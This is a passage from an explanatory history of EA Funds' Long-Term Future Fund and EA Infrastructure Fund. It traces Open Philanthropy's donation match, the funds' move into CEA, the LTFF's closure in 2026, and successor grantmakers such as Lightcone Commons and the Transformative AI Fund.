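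The value of the match depended on how the donor rated the two funders. Suppose a dollar in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio does *r* times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. A matched $1 donation adds $3 to the LTFF and takes $2 from the portfolio, so it does 3 − 2*r* times as much good as an unmatched dollar. Zhang worked out two cases in the comments on the appeal. If *r* is 0.9, a matched donation does only 1.2 times as much good as an unmatched one, and if *r* is 0.1, it does 2.8 times as much. The match adds nothing if *r* is 1, and if *r* is above 1.5, donating does net harm by the donor's own estimate.

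The LTFF's match was capped, so if later donors would have filled it anyway, an early donor only brought forward some of Open Philanthropy's money and did not increase the total over the six months. The EAIF never reached its cap, so each matched dollar there drew two more from Open Philanthropy. The match gave small donors some influence over Open Philanthropy's budget, which the fixed grants had not done, but the advertised tripling overstated what most of them achieved.

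### Was the match an exit grant?

Michael St Jules, commenting on the appeal, doubted that independence was the only reason. Open Philanthropy had once spun off its work on criminal justice reform with a last large grant, and St Jules thought the match might be similar. Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for longtermist grants, and the funds might no longer have met it. St Jules also suggested that Open Philanthropy might have preferred to choose grants itself and wanted its staff to have more time for that.

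Zabel's words are consistent with this reading. Open Philanthropy wanted to save money for the projects it liked best, declined to endorse the funds strongly, and promised nothing after six months, though it might offer another match, plausibly at a lower rate. Linch and calebp wrote that it also wanted fewer ties to EA Funds partly to protect its reputation, a motive that had little to do with the quality of the grants.

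There is less evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to take over the funds' work. An anonymous questioner asked why Open Philanthropy did not just pay for the LTFF's unfunded projects if they were as good as Habryka said. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Linch, calebp and colleagues, Habryka disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions and also thought it could not handle the volume. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy's community-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, while the LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half.

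Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. Many of the best applicants were probably in technical AI safety, where Open Philanthropy had no open application process and only one full-time grantmaker. Parikh added that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped "less than one might naively think", because Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to assessing good applications that the LTFF could not afford to fund.

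These answers count against the idea that Open Philanthropy was bringing the work in-house. They are compatible with St Jules's point about staff time, since an organisation that short of grantmakers would have been glad to have Bergal and Daniel's full attention. (St Jules accepted that the gain might be small.)

A match is also an odd way for a funder to leave. An exit grant normally gives the recipient a known sum to plan with, whereas the EAIF missed out on $1.5 million because too few other people donated. A match makes more sense if Open Philanthropy wanted the funds to find new supporters. But after the match, Open Philanthropy seems to have paid only for operating costs. So St Jules was largely right about what the match turned out to be, but may have been wrong about why Open Philanthropy offered it. Open Philanthropy could also have had both its stated reasons and a lower opinion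 of the funds.

### Would independence change the grants?

In a footnote to the August appeal, the managers predicted that the separation would bring no substantive shift in worldview, only a somewhat lower chance of repeating Open Philanthropy's mistakes. When a reader asked how EA Funds would make perspectives more diverse, Parikh first replied that it had no explicit plans to do so. The reader pointed out that diversity was the first aim on the list. Parikh accepted the criticism and withdrew the line, but still described the goal as finding the most cost-effective grants in the funds' own judgment, without deliberately diverging from Open Philanthropy's views.

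The LTFF's funding bar was also likely to stay close to Open Philanthropy's. Posting as Linch in the September question session, Zhang said that the LTFF had tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022. The 2023 funding shortage had pushed the LTFF's bar higher, but Zhang expected the two to be similar again by about October if fundraising went well. Independence could still matter, because two funders with the same bar can disagree about which projects clear it, but any difference would have to come from the managers' judgement and from whom they reached.

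The LTFF was likely to change how it treated organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded. A manager explained in the same session that Open Philanthropy had not wanted to fund an organisation both directly and through the LTFF, so the LTFF had evaluated fewer such organisations. This did not affect individuals. It probably explains the rumoured rule against applicants with Open Philanthropy funding. The manager hoped that matching would remove the problem, and planned to give Open Philanthropy's judgements less weight.

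One longtime donor had a different complaint, writing under the announcement that the LTFF and the EAIF looked like a "slush fund" from which Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures paid their friends. The donor hoped that separation would change this, but later acknowledged that the impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF. When asked for examples, the donor cited grants that paid students to run university groups, and said volunteers could have run them just as well. Zhang replied that most of these students were too young and too little known to be the grantmakers' friends.

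That is a good answer about student organisers, but the general complaint had some basis. LTFF managers had disclosed grants to friends and housemates in 2019. In the EAIF's question session in January 2024, Parikh said that evaluating people inside the community or with obvious credentials often takes much less time than evaluating strangers, and that a fund which relied on this too heavily would probably harm the community in the long run. The pressure to rely on it comes from a shortage of evaluators' time, which the separation from Open Philanthropy did not relieve.

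Other critics doubted that the LTFF was run well enough to be the alternative to Open Philanthropy. The fund promised on its website to reply within eight weeks. One participant in the September session cited its long delays and argued that donors who wanted a second funder should look elsewhere. Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed, having heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other established funders. JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, wrote under the announcement that dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close that organisation.

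## From the end of the match to the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund (2024 to December 2026)

After the match ended in February 2024, neither fund had a promise of grant money from Open Philanthropy, and both needed to persuade smaller donors to give. This was harder for the EAIF because most of its money had come from one institution with staff who could study its grants, and it now depended on people who might spend no more than an evening considering it.

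### A narrower purpose for the EAIF

The EAIF had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020, and Parikh found it hard to say what they were all for. Some of the money had gone to effective altruism groups and podcasts, and some to rationality meetups, AI safety retreats and early-stage global health projects that no other fund covered. Linch and colleagues explain in their plan of December 2023 that fund managers therefore had to compare things like a career in global health with one in long-term risks. Donors who disagreed about such comparisons could not easily tell whether the fund was doing well.

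Parikh's answer was "principles-first" effective altruism. The fund would support people trying to work out how to do the most good without assuming which cause mattered most. Research comparing causes, general university groups and tools such as the prediction site Manifold Markets would qualify, but an introductory website about AI safety or a student club devoted to global health would not. A group for professionals in an American tech hub was a borderline case because it might focus mostly on AI safety, which the LTFF covered.

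A commenter named Jason pointed out that community projects about AI or animals could apply to another of the EA Funds, but those about global health could not, because the global health fund did not take applications. They might have to turn to Open Philanthropy, when part of the point was to rely on it less. Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem, but doubted that donors to the global health fund wanted to pay for such work, and knew of few people willing to evaluate it. The new focus made the EAIF easier to judge but left some applicants with fewer funders.

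The plan was to hire a chair in early 2024 and try out the new focus that spring. Two years later the EAIF still had no full-time head, and CEA described it as in "maintenance mode". Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, opened a search that spring. He wanted the new head to decide the fund's focus and how it should fit in with other funders, so the principles-first plan may change again. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board later listed the job with a new deadline of 11 August 2026.

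### Good Ventures leaves some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the grantees' work was still valuable. Its leaders had taken on more areas than they had time and energy for.

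The announcement did not list the areas. A commenter who knew the animal welfare field named wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, digital minds (whether AI systems could have morally important experiences) and gene editing. The cuts were small for Good Ventures but severe for some grantees. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost the funder behind much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, agreed to keep the insect work going through 2026, but other projects still had no secure funding.

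Moskovitz joined the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum and said that money was not the main constraint. He said every cause took some of his attention, which was harder to spare for causes he found less convincing. He had long considered funding insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, but he was still not persuaded and preferred that someone who strongly believed in it take over.

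This is a good argument for having independent funders. A smaller fund should probably hesitate over a project that a large donor turned down as not cost-effective, but if the donor only lacked the attention to spare, the smaller fund may find something excellent that nobody else is paying for. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said much the same in response to the announcement. He expected Open Philanthropy to set a higher bar for grants that used up Good Ventures' limited attention, and thought the remaining opportunities would therefore look better to other donors.

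Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who ran Lightcone Infrastructure, was less forgiving. He had spent years on projects meant to bring in more funders, including Lightspeed Grants, and complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for them and discouraged the work. Moskovitz replied that he and Habryka both wanted more varied funding, and that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy might have hindered those efforts.

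On 1 October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, some of them case by case. Applicants working on digital minds had gone nearly 16 months without the field's largest donor. Berger did not think the change was huge, because Open Philanthropy could now take some projects to other donors, who had supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*).

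### The LTFF's case for filling the gaps

In late 2024 an LTFF manager argued that the fund should support projects like these. If Good Ventures left an area for reasons other than expected impact, a well-funded LTFF could step in. It also took applications all year, worried less than most funders about bad publicity, and paid for AI safety researchers outside the big AI companies, who might be freer to criticise them.

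The argument relied most on technical AI safety. The manager wrote that Open Philanthropy's grants in that field tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, and that the organisation funded little technical work compared with the rest of its catastrophic-risk portfolio. Other programmes had high minimum grants, opened only at certain times or soon disappeared. As evidence of demand, the manager reported that more than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications.

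The MATS figure shows that promising researchers wanted the LTFF's money, but not that they lacked other funding options. Open Philanthropy's technical team was also spending a good deal by then, including, according to Berger, roughly $25 million on projects to build better tests of what AI agents can do. That money did little for a researcher who needed $40,000 for six months of unrelated work, so the funding gap was more in small grants than in technical AI safety as a whole. One reader suggested leaving career-transition grants mostly to Open Philanthropy, which already made them, so that the LTFF could concentrate on what Open Philanthropy would not fund. The manager already expected to make fewer grants to beginners, since courses and mentorship programmes now served them better.

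The manager thought the fund needed well over $1 million a year. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million would pay for ten person-years of work, perhaps five to ten people in training and two to five independent researchers. The $1 million a year was meant as a minimum, but it was still far less than the $1 million a month the fund had wanted in August 2023.

How much the LTFF spent after the match is uncertain, but its lifetime total sets a limit. By August 2026 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Roughly $21 million of that went out in 2020, in 2022 and between March 2023 and March 2024. Even if the other $14 million had all gone out after March 2024, the fund would have averaged only about $500,000 a month. It must have spent less, because the $14 million also has to cover 2021 and most of the early years. (The sum assumes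 that the total includes grants the LTFF did not report publicly.)

### Back inside CEA

EA Funds needed a new legal home because Effective Ventures was winding down. In April 2025 CEA and EA Funds announced that they would merge and leave together. Running a charity that makes grants in several countries is difficult, and they thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA, which was already building its own legal, finance and operations teams. The merger took effect on 1 July, although leaving Effective Ventures took longer. Its immediate effect on applicants was a two-month pause in processing new grants.

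This did not make the grants themselves dependent on Open Philanthropy again. CEA and EA Funds stated that Open Philanthropy no longer paid for EA Funds' grantmaking and that they did not expect this to change. They also promised to restrict donations to the fund that received them, so CEA could not use LTFF money for its own costs.

Open Philanthropy was still paying towards EA Funds' operating costs in January 2025, and CEA expected this support to continue after the merger as part of Open Philanthropy's funding of CEA. CEA hoped to find other donors for more of these costs, and had already found some for the Animal Welfare Fund. Until it found enough, EA Funds would rely on Open Philanthropy for overheads much as before, but the money would come through CEA, a larger organisation, which makes the dependence harder to see from outside. CEA spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, and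 it is hard to judge how much EA Funds now depends on Open Philanthropy without knowing how much of that money Open Philanthropy provided.

While Parikh was temporary head of the LTFF, the fund's description on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly, listed grantmakers from Open Philanthropy and CEA among its advisers.

The merger also created a conflict of interest unrelated to Open Philanthropy, because the EAIF funds some of the same kinds of work that CEA does. CEA and EA Funds acknowledged that grantmakers inside CEA might favour its interests, and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money. Watine's plan for the EAIF brings the fund and CEA even closer, because the fund's new head will also run CEA's own grants to local and national groups.

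### Why the LTFF closed

EA Funds closed the LTFF on 11 August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) gave three main reasons and noted that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

One reason was that the LTFF was no longer one of the few funders of AI safety, as it had been when it started. Several funders now made large numbers of grants for technical research, policy and career changes. One of the newer ones, Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, had supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. In late 2024 the LTFF manager had doubted that full replacements would appear soon, and had seen similar hopes fail since 2022. Parikh did not claim that anyone had replaced the whole fund.

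The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for example, had just started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons.

The third reason was legal and reputational friction inside CEA. Most LTFF grants caused no trouble, but many of those Parikh was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or to work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to more risk. Over time, Parikh had begun to consider only what CEA could comfortably handle. Parikh thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but did not want to make it personally.

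EA Funds had separated from Open Philanthropy partly so that it could back projects Open Philanthropy found less promising, and the LTFF had told donors it could tolerate more reputational risk than other funders. A new host with its own reputation to protect then narrowed what the fund's head would consider, without any involvement from Open Philanthropy.

The LTFF still had about $3.7 million, so money was probably not the problem by then. People also disagreed about who should make grants. CEA had written early in 2026 that it expected to relaunch the fund with a new name and scope, and it wanted a full-time head. Watine called the need for full-time leaders "a very obvious lesson" and pointed to the Animal Welfare Fund, which went from raising about $3 million a year to about $10 million after it got a full-time leader. Parikh accepted that full-time staff were good at getting through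 many small applications, but thought the best judgement came from people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research.

The LTFF's history gives some support to both. Its part-time managers found projects that larger funders had missed, but also kept applicants waiting. The Animal Welfare Fund's growth is strong evidence that a full-time head can raise money, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the grants.

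### Where the remaining money went

Parikh planned to give about a quarter of the balance ($0.9 million) to a new AI fund at CEA. The other three-quarters, about $2.8 million, would go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, with the LTFF's managers still making the final decisions. Much of it would pass through Lightcone Commons. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected about $2 million from the LTFF, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for the fund's ordinary process.

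Lightcone Commons lets several donors choose grants together. Each donor ranks projects or names evaluators whose rankings to follow. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if a donor with $10 million and the LTFF with $2 million both want to give a project $60,000, the larger donor pays $50,000 and the LTFF pays $10,000.

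Fungibility is again a problem here, because the larger donor would have paid the full $60,000 without the LTFF. The LTFF's $10,000 therefore mostly frees money for the next project on the larger donor's list. The LTFF's money makes the clearest difference when its managers fund projects that nobody else wants to fund.

Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round came to about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, would give $10 million if others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz would give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Habryka lists Moskovitz as an individual and does not attribute this money to Coefficient Giving. Two years after their exchange about Lightspeed Grants, Moskovitz was backing a platform that Habryka had built partly from Lightspeed's software. The platform brought in donors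 who had no part in Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF, but about a fifth of the expected money was still to come from Open Philanthropy's main donor.

Habryka ran the platform and was also one of its evaluators. Parikh was an evaluator, led the LTFF and managed the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million of its own. Lightcone waived its 5% in fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the bigger issue was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Other donors and evaluators can read and challenge most of the evaluations, which may help, but they cannot block a grant.

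By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled the first round's grants.

### The Transformative AI Fund and its neighbours

CEA's new fund opened on the day the LTFF closed (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Parikh had decided not to pass on the LTFF's name, reasoning that its reputation rested on particular people's judgement and that the new team should earn its own. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time with Parikh as an adviser, and was hiring a second grantmaker at the launch.

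EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, with few above $300,000. The fund has a narrower scope than the LTFF. It will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only if that work involves AI, though it is open to some work on digital minds.

In arguing for small grants, Lundin forecasts that people made rich by AI will soon give away far more money, perhaps $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Lundin argues that AI safety has too few organisations to use its share well. Someone with a secure job may not spend months raising money for a new project, but a first grant of $25,000 could pay for a pilot. Larger funders could take over later, as the LTFF had hoped they would. Lundin expects most of the grants to achieve little and a few big successes to justify the rest.

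This seems to conflict with Parikh's view that other funders now support much of what the LTFF used to fund. They may both be right, because Lundin thinks the field has plenty of training courses and fellowships but much less help for starting organisations. If so, the new fund should not spend most of its money on grants for study and career changes, which made up much of the LTFF's early work.

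Small applicants can now apply directly to Coefficient Giving in several ways. In 2024 its capacity-building team opened two calls for proposals, one for work that prepares people and institutions for risks from transformative AI, and one for programmes and events on catastrophic risks. It also supports career changes. Individuals can apply for the events funding at any time, according to *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism*, and most hear back within three months. Claire Zabel, whose team once financed the LTFF and the EAIF, helps lead Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* fund, which has made more than 570 grants.

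| Funder | Suited to | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | New AI projects, mostly $10,000 to $150,000 | No target published at launch |
| Lightcone Commons | Individuals, charities and companies, with no fixed grant size | About two to five months |
| Coefficient Giving's events funding | Courses, fellowships, conferences and retreats | Mostly under three months |

Someone with a small AI safety project therefore has more places to apply than in 2017. The LTFF would consider almost any project that might help the long-term future, including pandemic work with no link to AI, and that breadth has been harder to replace.

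The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million, apparently the LTFF's seed grant, and was trying to raise several times more. Giving What We Can accepts donations for it but has not evaluated it and does not yet recommend it. At the launch, Lundin declined to promise response times, asked donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, and said the first would appear before the end of 2026.
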